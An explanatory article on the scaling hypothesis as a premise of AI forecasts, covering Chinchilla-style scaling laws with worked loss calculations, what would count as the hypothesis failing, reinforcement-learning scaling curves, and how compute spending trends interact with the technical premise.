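# The scaling hypothesis as a premise in AI forecasting

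## What the scaling hypothesis claims

The scaling hypothesis is the claim that more computing power, used with suitable data and known methods, reliably yields more capable AI models. It took its present form around 2020, when researchers found that the error of a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power to train it. Many AI forecasts now rest on the premise that the hypothesis will keep holding over the range of computing power and the years they cover. Forecasters disagree about what would count as the premise failing, but they share a vocabulary and mostly use the same formula.

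### What goes into a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Training sets its adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, the model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to slightly raise the probability of the token that did come next. For a large model, this process repeats over trillions of tokens.

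Pretraining loss measures how well pretraining has worked. Researchers take text the model has not seen and look up the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. A lower loss is better, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave every actual next token a probability of 1.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates it at about six operations per parameter per token. Passing a token through the model takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

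The classic scaling laws cover only pretraining, but developers also use compute in later stages. In reinforcement learning, they reward the pretrained model for good answers or completed tasks. The model also uses inference compute every time it answers, and developers can increase the amount by letting it write out long intermediate steps first. One kind of compute can partly substitute for another. For example, the textbook chapter *Scaling* describes a smaller model that matches a much larger one by using more computation on each problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, including extra inference compute, though more pretraining compute still helps.

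### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its size, training data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues fitted several, using models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. All were power laws, meaning that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the number of parameters, with enough training data, cut the loss by about 5 per cent whether the model was small or large.

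The version that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that even an ideal model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The published fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

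"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the token count only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as an older model, Gopher, which had four times the parameters and was trained on far less data. Chinchilla did better on nearly everything they measured.

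Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With the published constants, the size penalty is 0.083 and the data penalty is 0.163, so the loss is about 1.94. Multiplying both parameters and tokens by ten raises compute a hundredfold. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and the data penalty by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, which reduces the loss to 1.81.

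That is a fall of about 6 per cent for a hundred times the compute. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from roughly 14 to 16 per cent. The improvement looks larger if we count only the part of the loss above the floor, which halves from 0.25 to 0.12. Increasing the number of parameters alone would not achieve the same result. A model with infinitely many parameters but still only 1.4 trillion training tokens would have a loss of about 1.85, worse than the 700-billion-parameter model trained on more text.

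The original constants turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the same formula. They got different values, including a higher floor (E = 1.82) and a data exponent of 0.37 instead of 0.28. One cause was that the original team's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors across data points instead of summing them, which one of that team's lead authors confirmed. Rounding in the published constants added further error. The correction also matters in practice, because the original constants imply an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, while the re-fit gives about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

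| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 re-fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 1.85 |

Both columns flatten in the same way. Each further hundredfold increase brings about half the gain of the one before, or a little less. The columns differ in how much is left to gain. After the first hundredfold increase, the model is 0.12 above the floor with the old constants and 0.07 above it with the new ones. The lower rows of both columns deserve little trust, because the third model is more than 400 times the size of the largest one used in the fit, and the formula leaves out some curvature that Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed in their data.

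In 2026, researchers were still building on this formula and arguing about how to fit it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) looks for biases in a popular shortcut for estimating the exponents, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) addresses the difficulty of determining all the constants. Developers often depart from the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter on purpose. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, that ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model. Training a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter uses training compute less efficiently, but the resulting model is cheap to run.

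### From loss to ability

The formula relates the error in predicting text to two other measured quantities, whereas the scaling hypothesis is a claim about what models can do, such as answering questions, writing programs and proving theorems. The law could hold perfectly while the hypothesis failed, if the remaining reductions in loss came from things nobody cares about. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that someone would have to check whether continued improvement in loss led to improvement on relevant language tasks. They thought abilities might improve more or less than the loss suggested, since a smooth curve can conceal abrupt changes in what a model can do.

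The Chinchilla experiment offers some early evidence that models with lower loss are also more able. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and scored higher on MMLU, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) covering 57 academic and professional subjects, by 67.6 per cent to 60.0. But it did worse than Gopher on four of the subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters who want a single number for ability now tend to use a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This reduces the effect of such exceptions but also makes them harder to see.

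The idea that general methods using more computation outperform methods built on human knowledge is older than the scaling laws. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, drew it from seventy years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in what people know about the problem, which helped for a while and then stalled. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, general methods that could make use of any amount of computation. The lesson was bitter because researchers had put so much work into the knowledge-based methods. Sutton attributed the pattern to the steady fall in the cost of computation, which forecasters call improving price-performance (the amount of compute one dollar buys). His claim is a historical generalisation about which kind of method works better in the long run. The essay includes no curve relating performance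 to compute, and it gives no reason to expect any particular ability at any particular amount of compute.

Gwern Branwen went further a year later in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), prompted by OpenAI's language model GPT-3. GPT-3 is a neural network (NN) with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as its predecessor. It could pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had designed it to. Branwen's strong form of the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they "can simply train ever larger NNs and ever more sophisticated behavior will emerge naturally". Branwen argued that this happens because sophisticated behaviour becomes the easiest way for a network to do well on a large enough variety of tasks and data.

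Branwen contrasted this strong form with a weak one, which the essay attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. In the weak form, general intelligence also needs the right algorithms, which researchers must find piece by piece, though each piece will then scale. The label's meaning has since shifted. *Scaling* defines the weak hypothesis as the view that scale remains the main driver of progress but needs targeted improvements to get past specific bottlenecks. This is much closer to the strong form than the position attributed to DeepMind. A forecast can rest on a weaker claim than either, such as "more compute will keep producing better models until 2030", which does not commit anyone to a view about how general intelligence will arrive.

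Branwen argued that a few hundredths of a point of loss can matter because of what a model learns last. It first quickly learns simple patterns, such as which letters are common, which strings are words, and which words tend to appear together. These account for most of the error, while understanding lowers the average loss very little. A model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman's name scores less than 0.02 bits per character better than one that guesses at random, yet any reader would notice the difference immediately. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argued that the remaining gap between models and people must contain nearly everything models still got wrong about causes, motives and logic. On this account, the numbers in the table are small because what is left to learn is rare in text, though it may be the valuable part.

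The argument is a good reason not to dismiss small improvements, but a weak basis for predicting what they will bring. Branwen admitted to long finding it unconvincing, more like a magic trick than a proof. Perhaps examples of reasoning are so sparse that a model would need more text than exists to learn from them, or perhaps a model would keep absorbing facts and never learn to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind. In the essay's question-and-answer passage, Branwen replied "I don't know" when asked what a still larger model would learn.

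Others drew the opposite conclusion from the same model. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* lays out the enthusiasts' case, which starts from the fact that the loss was still falling, and then predicts that larger models will be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 wasn't. Later results count against that forecast. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that leading systems achieved gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. But those systems had also undergone heavy reinforcement learning and used a lot of inference compute, so their success doesn't show that larger pretraining runs would have been enough.

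### Counting better methods as compute

Developers improve their methods as well as increasing their compute budgets, and forecasters use the compute-equivalent gain to express both in the same unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines this gain by comparing the performance of two models trained with the same compute C, one using the old method and one using the new. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is an estimate of the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's result, so a gain of 5 means the old method would have needed five times the compute. In the worked example above, a trick that reduced Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81 without using more compute would have a gain of about 100.

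Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain from all improvements in methods since a reference date. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an early estimate of its growth. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier fell by a factor of 25. They multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, a figure they called speculative. For language models, Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, combined fourfold yearly growth in compute with a 2.5-fold yearly gain in efficiency to get a tenfold yearly rise.

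Multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute is a simplification. A compute-equivalent gain depends on the measure of performance. Davidson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to more than a 3,900-fold increase in compute on tests of instruction-following, but gave no gain on many other language benchmarks. The gain can also depend on scale. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, gives the hypothetical example of an innovation that reduces the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for an enormous one. There is some evidence that the important algorithms are scale-dependent in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes: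 the move to the transformer, the architecture used by both GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and the rebalancing of parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed. Both changes give larger efficiency gains in larger training runs. If that is right, part of the apparent progress in methods over those years came from spending more on compute, and the two factors in effective compute are not independent.

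## What would count as the hypothesis holding or failing

Forecasters rely on at least four versions of the scaling hypothesis, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others. The versions are listed here from least to most ambitious.

| Version of the premise | What would refute it | A forecast that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss keeps falling as the fitted law predicts | A well-run larger training run lands clearly above the curve | The loss of a developer's next model |
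| General capability scores keep rising with compute | Models trained with more compute stop scoring higher on a capability index | Benchmark scores two years from now |
| Economically useful ability keeps rising with compute | Larger models score higher but can do no more paid work | The share of office work that AI could do |
| Scaling known methods is enough for human-level AI | Progress stalls below human level until someone finds a new method | A date for human-level AI, read off a compute trend |

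The evidence is strongest for the claim about loss. Bengio and colleagues write that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. The other versions of the hypothesis have shorter and less consistent records, so a forecaster who starts from the loss curve needs some further assumptions to reach them.

### How one version can hold while the next fails

Loss can fall without predictable gains in ability. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks on which an earlier team had tested models of different sizes. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped suddenly. Since a sudden jump is still an improvement, more than 39 per cent of the tasks may have improved, but only those 18 could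 be safely extrapolated. This makes a particular skill hard to predict, but it matters much less for predicting a capability index, which averages out many such irregularities.

Scores can also rise without much gain in usefulness. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming impressive at the rate optimists had predicted, but useful only at the slower rate sceptics had predicted. He thought this was because developers train models on skills they pick in advance, while real jobs are full of small tasks specific to one workplace. One example came from a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage (a type of immune cell). A developer could easily train a model to do that, but building a separate training pipeline for the way each laboratory prepares its slides would cost more than it saved. Bengio and colleagues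 note that OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with the scaling laws. That case is harder to interpret, because a model can be more useful than its predecessor and still not be worth what it costs to run.

Finally, AI models could keep getting more useful without reaching human level. Patel expected at the time that by 2030 they would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year without having automated all knowledge work. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, but reports that some researchers are betting such a crude strategy can't produce superintelligence.

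The table orders the versions by ambition, but the more ambitious versions don't always imply the less ambitious ones. If pretraining loss stopped falling but reinforcement learning still brought models to human level, the most ambitious version would be true and the least ambitious one false.

Many forecasts and policies don't depend on the most ambitious version of the scaling hypothesis. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested that regulators could exempt models trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOP from rules meant for the most capable systems. The exemption makes sense if compute is a fair guide to general capability, whether or not scaling ever leads to human-level AI. Predicting when human-level AI will arrive from a chart of training compute requires much stronger assumptions. The loss curve has been reliable so far, but that supports only a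 small part of them.

### The technical claim and the practical claim

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024), a philosophy of science manuscript, separates a technical claim about loss from a practical claim about what models can do. The technical claim, which they call the weak hypothesis, is that error on held-out data falls as a power law of compute. Branwen used that label for something else. The claim is easy to test, because it would be false if loss stopped falling as compute grew. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also call it uninteresting, because nobody would care about loss if it had no connection with ability.

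The practical claim, which Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the strong hypothesis, is that new cognitive abilities emerge as loss falls. Its supporters reason that a model can predict unfamiliar text well only by finding compact regularities in its training text, and that the best way to find them is to model whatever produced the text. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that nobody can refute this claim as it stands, because supporters expect the new abilities to be both sudden and unpredictable. Someone who never says which ability will appear, or at what scale, can count every new ability as a success and answer every missing one by asking for a larger model. The abilities are also hard to measure. Human intelligence tests are informative because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin see no comparable reason to think that the same tests measure a single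 underlying ability in a language model.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's argument succeeds against the claim that unspecified abilities will emerge, but a forecaster can avoid it by naming the ability beforehand. For example, a single training run could refute the claim that a model trained with 10^27 FLOP will solve 80 per cent of a given set of problems. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions before running the experiment and use several kinds of measure.

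They may also be too quick to dismiss the technical claim. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier result that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ, provided that their pretraining data is the same. If so, the loss contains a lot of information about ability, although nobody can predict from it which abilities a model will have at a given loss. Forecasters also can't count on the data staying the same, since developers can change it from one generation of models to the next.

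The definition in *Frontier AI Regulation* is a practical claim that is hard to refute. Anderljung and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the expectation that scale will remain "a primary predictor and determinant of model capabilities", and that scaling existing and foreseeable techniques will continue to produce many capabilities beyond those of current systems. They give no number for "many" and no end date, and "foreseeable" leaves room for methods that nobody has built yet. They distinguish this from a safer claim, that the most capable models will probably keep using vast amounts of compute even if growth in scale slows. Evidence for the safer claim is easy to mistake for evidence that extra compute still brings large gains.

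Bengio and colleagues caution that the fitted laws are empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees. Researchers inferred them from past behaviour, and they may break down at amounts of compute or data beyond current experience. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more hopeful, noting that the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke also began as empirical regularities and that scientists explained them later. That history is a good reason to take the scaling laws seriously, but it doesn't justify extending them indefinitely. Hooke's law says that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and it fails once the force is large enough to deform the spring permanently. Engineers can measure that point for a given spring, but nobody knows where the corresponding point is for language models, or whether there is one.

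### What a forecaster has to specify

To make the premise testable, a forecaster has to specify which compute counts, what range of compute the premise covers, how to measure improvement, and how much improvement is enough.

Whether the hypothesis can fail depends partly on how compute is counted. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, includes a checklist for people who fit these laws, covering how they calculated compute, which parameters they left out, and whether any model was trained on the same data more than once. A forecaster must also choose between physical compute and effective compute, which includes gains from better methods. Researchers convert those gains into an equivalent amount of compute based on the improvement in results, so the claim that more effective compute gives better results is close to true by definition. To be testable, the premise must be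 stated in terms of physical compute, with methods held fixed or their contribution estimated separately.

The range matters because success over the next tenfold increase is weak evidence of success over the next ten-thousandfold. It also has to be wide enough to reveal a trend. When Lourie and colleagues compared two sets of models on the reading-comprehension test BoolQ, they saw a trend in one set but not in the other, whose models covered too narrow a band of losses to reveal it.

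Even loss depends on which held-out text researchers use. The same study found that switching from web text to computer code could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. In tests of ability, some sudden jumps disappear when researchers give partial credit instead of marking answers right or wrong, so some researchers call the jumps a mirage. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, such as how often a self-driving car crashes. They add that it's often unclear in advance which form of partial credit would predict the real outcome. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem might be "less wrong" because the number is close, or because the model made only one mistaken step.

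The improvement needed for the hypothesis to hold depends on which fitted curve the forecaster uses. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the 2022 constants give a loss of 1.81 and the 2024 re-fit gives 1.89. A run that ended at 1.89 would match the re-fit but achieve less than half the improvement predicted by the 2022 constants, so observers using different curves could disagree about whether scaling had held.

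A wrong estimate of the floor can cause a similar confusion. Raw loss flattens as it nears the floor, so researchers subtract the floor before checking whether the remainder follows a straight line on logarithmic axes, shrinking by the same factor with each hundredfold increase in compute. Suppose the re-fit is right and the true floor is 1.82. The losses in its column of the table were 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85, and subtracting 1.82 leaves a remainder that falls by a little more than half each time. Subtracting the older floor of 1.69 would instead leave 0.28, 0.20 and 0.16, which falls by 29 per cent and then by only 20. That would look like a bend in the line even though the law was holding exactly.

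A bend can also come from poor tuning. Before training, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how far each step adjusts the model. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained small models with many combinations of these settings and fitted scaling laws to the best results. They found no scaling law with 4 combinations at each size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Larger models were easier to tune. The share of combinations that came close to the best result rose from 7.9 per cent at 4 million parameters, the smallest size, to 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

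This lets defenders of the hypothesis legitimately blame a disappointing run on inadequate tuning, but they could give that excuse every time. The remedy is to agree beforehand on how much tuning a fair test requires. The excuse should get weaker as models grow, if tuning keeps getting easier at sizes far beyond those in the experiment.

### Ranking six possible disappointments

In *Leon Lang's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, Lang complained that people who say "scaling breaks down" mean wildly different things, and listed six meanings. A commenter replied by asking for the same precision from people who say that scaling works. The replies also include one commenter's ranking of the six meanings by how strongly each would count against the hypothesis.

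| Possible outcome | The commenter's verdict |
|---|---|
| The loss curve bends, even after researchers subtract the floor | Evidence against, but the weakest |
| Loss stays on the line, but performance on tasks doesn't improve | Somewhat stronger evidence |
| Performance improves, but too slowly to justify scaling this kind of system further | The strongest evidence short of refutation |
| One of the outcomes above occurs, and synthetic or higher-quality data doesn't help | Refutes the hypothesis |
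| Pretrained models, reasoning models and agents all fail to benefit reasonably from scaling up | Refutes the hypothesis |
| Nothing that developers can scale up within two or three years succeeds well enough to motivate computing clusters costing around $100 billion | Refutes the hypothesis |

The ranking follows from the commenter's definition, roughly that more compute and data reliably make AI better at economically important jobs. For someone who makes only the technical claim about loss, the bend would be decisive and stagnant task performance would be irrelevant.

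Two of the verdicts are doubtful even on the commenter's own definition. A bend that persists with better data would rule out a shortage of good text as the cause, but models could still become more useful through later stages of training. The outcome about $100 billion clusters depends on investors as well as the technology. Ability might keep rising with compute, but too slowly to attract that much money. The commenter partly conceded this, saying that such an outcome would greatly lengthen their timelines unless governments paid for the next clusters.

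If pretrained models, reasoning models and agents all failed, that would be the best candidate for a refutation, because together they cover every main way of using more compute known at the time. This test still needs a number in place of "reasonably".

### The objection that the definition keeps widening

Many people now count reinforcement learning and inference compute as scaling, along with pretraining. Critics object that this makes the hypothesis impossible to refute, since its defenders can always point to another kind of compute when one stops producing gains. Another commenter in Lang's thread argued that the debate about barriers to scaling is about whether developers will keep getting similar returns by doing the same things. Developers might always find something new that works, and in the commenter's view inference compute and synthetic data were, at the time, hypotheses that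 might or might not succeed.

Patel accused optimists of using the prestige of pretraining to justify confident projections about reinforcement learning. Pretraining had a clean trend across many orders of magnitude, but Patel knew of no well-fitted public trend for reinforcement learning. Patel is right about the evidence. A power law for predicting text gives no reason to expect any particular return from rewarding correct answers, because the training signal and the measure of success are both different.

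The best reply is that each kind of compute can have its own curve, and each curve can fail. Two months before Patel's essay, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) had proposed one for reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes this kind of curve as:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's performance after C units of reinforcement learning compute, for example the share of problems it solves. R₀ is its starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which it has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20 per cent with a ceiling of 60 per cent, and B is 1. It reaches 40 per cent at C_mid, about 56 per cent with ten times that compute, and just under 60 per cent with a hundred times. The curve could fit perfectly even where more compute brings almost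 no improvement, which is one more reason to state how much improvement is enough for the hypothesis to hold.

The reply works only if forecasters state in advance which kinds of compute they are counting and fix a date for "known methods". Under that rule, the success of reinforcement learning doesn't vindicate a 2020 forecast about pretraining alone, because the gains came from a later method. A forecaster writing in 2026 can include reinforcement learning from the start, but then has to accept disappointing results from it as evidence against the premise. Patel cited one such result, Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold to give a boost comparable to a new GPT generation. The estimate may be wrong, but a finding of this kind could count against the wider hypothesis.

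The curves for reinforcement learning are still a weak basis for long forecasts. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* compares the curve above with a simpler one, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance. Both fit the observed data almost perfectly, but only the curve above has a ceiling, and most training runs stop well before reaching it. Predictions in mathematics were highly reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, while those in coding and planning were more variable. Developers have extended pretraining curves much further. Meta chose the size of its largest Llama 3 model by extrapolating to about 4,000 times the compute of its test runs, by one estimate in Lang's thread. A forecast for 2030 that counts reinforcement learning compute can be refutable even if little published evidence supports the size of the gains it predicts.

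## Why the technical premise is kept apart from what companies do

A forecast of what AI will be able to do in a given year combines two functions. One is technical: it gives the capability that developers get from a given amount of training compute. The other gives the amount of compute they will be using by that year. In symbols:

capability in year t = f(C(t)), where C(t) = spending in year t × price-performance in year t

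The premise is that f keeps rising over the range the forecast covers. C(t) depends on chip prices, company budgets and the law, and physical limits on power and chips may also hold it down. f is written as if methods were fixed, but they improve, so f itself shifts upwards over time.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) similarly divides the path from money to performance into two steps. Hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. The paper then combines the two into one measure that relates dollars directly to performance. This measure helps in working out who can afford a given capability, but it doesn't show on its own whether chips got cheaper or algorithms got better.

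Charts that plot AI progress against the calendar also can't show whether a slowdown comes from smaller gains per increase in compute or from slower growth in compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a capability index, and compute grows fourfold a year, so the index rises by about 6 points a year. If the rise later slows to 3 points a year, a tenfold increase may now add only 5 points, which would count against the premise. But the same slowdown could occur because companies now only double their compute each year, which would not count against the premise.

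Forecasters also need different evidence for each function. They can estimate f from training experiments, and C(t) from company accounts, chip orders and legislation. A new law could halve the growth of compute next year without changing how well a model predicts text after 10^27 FLOP of training with a given method.

### Four combinations

The premise can hold or fail, and companies can keep scaling or stop. The premise holds if training a larger model would give a result on the expected curve. Companies stop scaling if they keep training compute near its present level.

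| | Companies keep scaling | Companies stop |
|---|---|---|
| Premise holds | Compute rises, and larger models score about as well as the curve predicts | Compute levels off, and scores rise only through better methods. Anyone who does train a larger model gets the expected gain |
| Premise fails | Compute rises, but larger models score little better than smaller ones trained with the same methods | Compute levels off, and scores rise only through better methods. Disappointing results from the last large runs may be the only clue |

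The two cells on the right are hard to tell apart because nobody is running the experiment that would distinguish them. But if the premise holds, progress from scaling can resume as soon as someone pays for it, whereas if it fails, more money won't help until someone finds a better method.

To test the technical premise, an observer has to compare models trained with the same methods. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which does better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. That improvement can't count as evidence for the premise, because it came without an increase in training compute. When developers increase compute and improve their methods together, scores could keep rising for some time after the premise had failed.

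### Google DeepMind's chain of claims

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans and the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that developers will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm, defined as learning and search that use growing amounts of compute and data, helped by better algorithms. To answer the objection that this paradigm will "hit a wall", Shah and colleagues make three claims about the period up to 2030.

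The first is that increases in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have driven AI progress over the long run. The second is that these inputs can plausibly keep growing at their recent rates. Training compute for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the peak growth rates of mobile phone adoption (twofold a year) and human genome sequencing (3.3-fold). Shah and colleagues therefore thought it necessary to check whether such growth could continue. They relied on an earlier analysis of physical bottlenecks, which found that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, was feasible by 2030.

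They point out that technical feasibility does not mean developers will pay for such growth, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They think developers' willingness to spend will largely depend on whether intermediate models keep improving in ways that could produce significant economic value. They consider the investment plausible because pay for labour makes up more than half of world output, so the reward for automating labour would be enormous.

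Only the third claim is the premise, or something close to it: more compute and data, coupled with algorithmic advances, will keep delivering meaningful increases in capability. Shah and colleagues call the historical claim strongly supported and the evidence for continued growth in inputs solid, but they claim only "reasonable support" for the third, with some uncertainty. They argue that the paradigm has a long record of turning inputs into capability, so it would be surprising if it stopped, though they accept that it might.

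The order of the argument is sensible, but the separation is incomplete. The case for the second claim depends partly on the third, because developers will pay for larger runs only if earlier ones produce good results. The third claim is also weaker than the premise a forecaster needs, because the phrase "coupled with algorithmic advances" means it could come true even if better algorithms supplied all of the gains. Shah and colleagues support the historical claim by citing the dramatic growth in the compute and data that developers use for training, which they take to reflect a belief that these inputs matter. That growth is good evidence of what developers believe, but whether they are right depends on f.

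The distinction also matters for safety planning. Shah and colleagues expect that if the paradigm stopped producing more capable models, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would many of the dangers it addresses. That reassurance wouldn't apply if companies ran out of money while the premise still held, because another organisation could still pay to build the more dangerous models.

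### If spending stops growing

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, while the compute that a dollar buys had grown only 1.35-fold a year. The rest of the growth must have come mainly from larger budgets, which implies that spending roughly tripled each year (4 / 1.35 ≈ 2.96). This agrees with Korinek's figure for frontier companies. Shah and colleagues cite a lower estimate, that the cost of training frontier systems grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024.

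A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year takes ln 10 / ln g years to increase tenfold. In the table, price-performance always grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, and only the budget varies.

| Yearly change in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Years for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly triples | 4× | 1.7 |
| Doubles | 2.7× | 2.3 |
| Rises by 20 per cent | 1.62× | 4.8 |
| Stays flat | 1.35× | 7.7 |
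| Falls by 26 per cent | None | Never |

If spending stayed flat, a tenfold increase in compute would take 7.7 years instead of 1.7, but the scaling premise would not change. The hundredfold increase that lowers a model's loss from 1.94 to 1.81 under the 2022 Chinchilla constants would take about 15 years instead of 3.3, but the final loss would be the same. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, developers will reach 10,000 times GPT-4's compute around 2030. If they had frozen their budgets when GPT-4 came out in 2023, they would get there around 2054.

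A forecaster could therefore be entirely right about the technology and still get the date wrong by decades. More recent figures make the forecast depend even more on budgets. Bengio and colleagues estimate in their 2026 edition that training compute is growing about fivefold a year. If price-performance kept improving at the same rate as before, spending would have to grow 3.7-fold a year.

Flat spending would slow capability less than it slows compute. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three each year. If that rate held under flat spending, effective compute would still grow about fourfold a year, compared with twelvefold on the old trend. But algorithmic progress would probably slow too. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that its pace is closely tied to investment, and the gains from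 scale-dependent algorithms would shrink if training runs stopped growing. Chipmakers might also improve their products more slowly if their largest customers stopped increasing their purchases.

Bengio and colleagues note that most of AI companies' compute spending goes on research and development. A company could spend more on compute for years without increasing the size of its largest training run, because it was running more experiments or serving more users. Data centre investment is therefore a poor guide to C(t) if the forecast is about training compute.

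### Why the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied

A forecaster who has split the forecast in two can't simply multiply the probability that the premise holds by the probability that companies keep scaling, because the two aren't independent. Shah and colleagues' remark about intermediate models explains the connection, since investors watch those models' results.

Suppose, for illustration, that the premise has a 70 per cent chance of holding over the next hundredfold increase in compute. Suppose also that companies have an 80 per cent chance of paying for the whole increase if the premise holds, but a 20 per cent chance if it fails, because early results disappoint. The overall probability that companies pay for the whole increase is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 per cent.

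| Outcome | Multiplying as if independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Premise holds, companies keep scaling | 43% | 56% |
| Premise holds, companies stop | 27% | 14% |
| Premise fails, companies keep scaling | 19% | 6% |
| Premise fails, companies stop | 11% | 24% |

Multiplying the probabilities puts too much weight on the two mixed outcomes. It understates the probability of continued rapid progress and more than halves the probability that the premise fails and companies stop. A forecaster can avoid this by estimating how likely companies are to keep scaling if the premise holds and, separately, if it fails.

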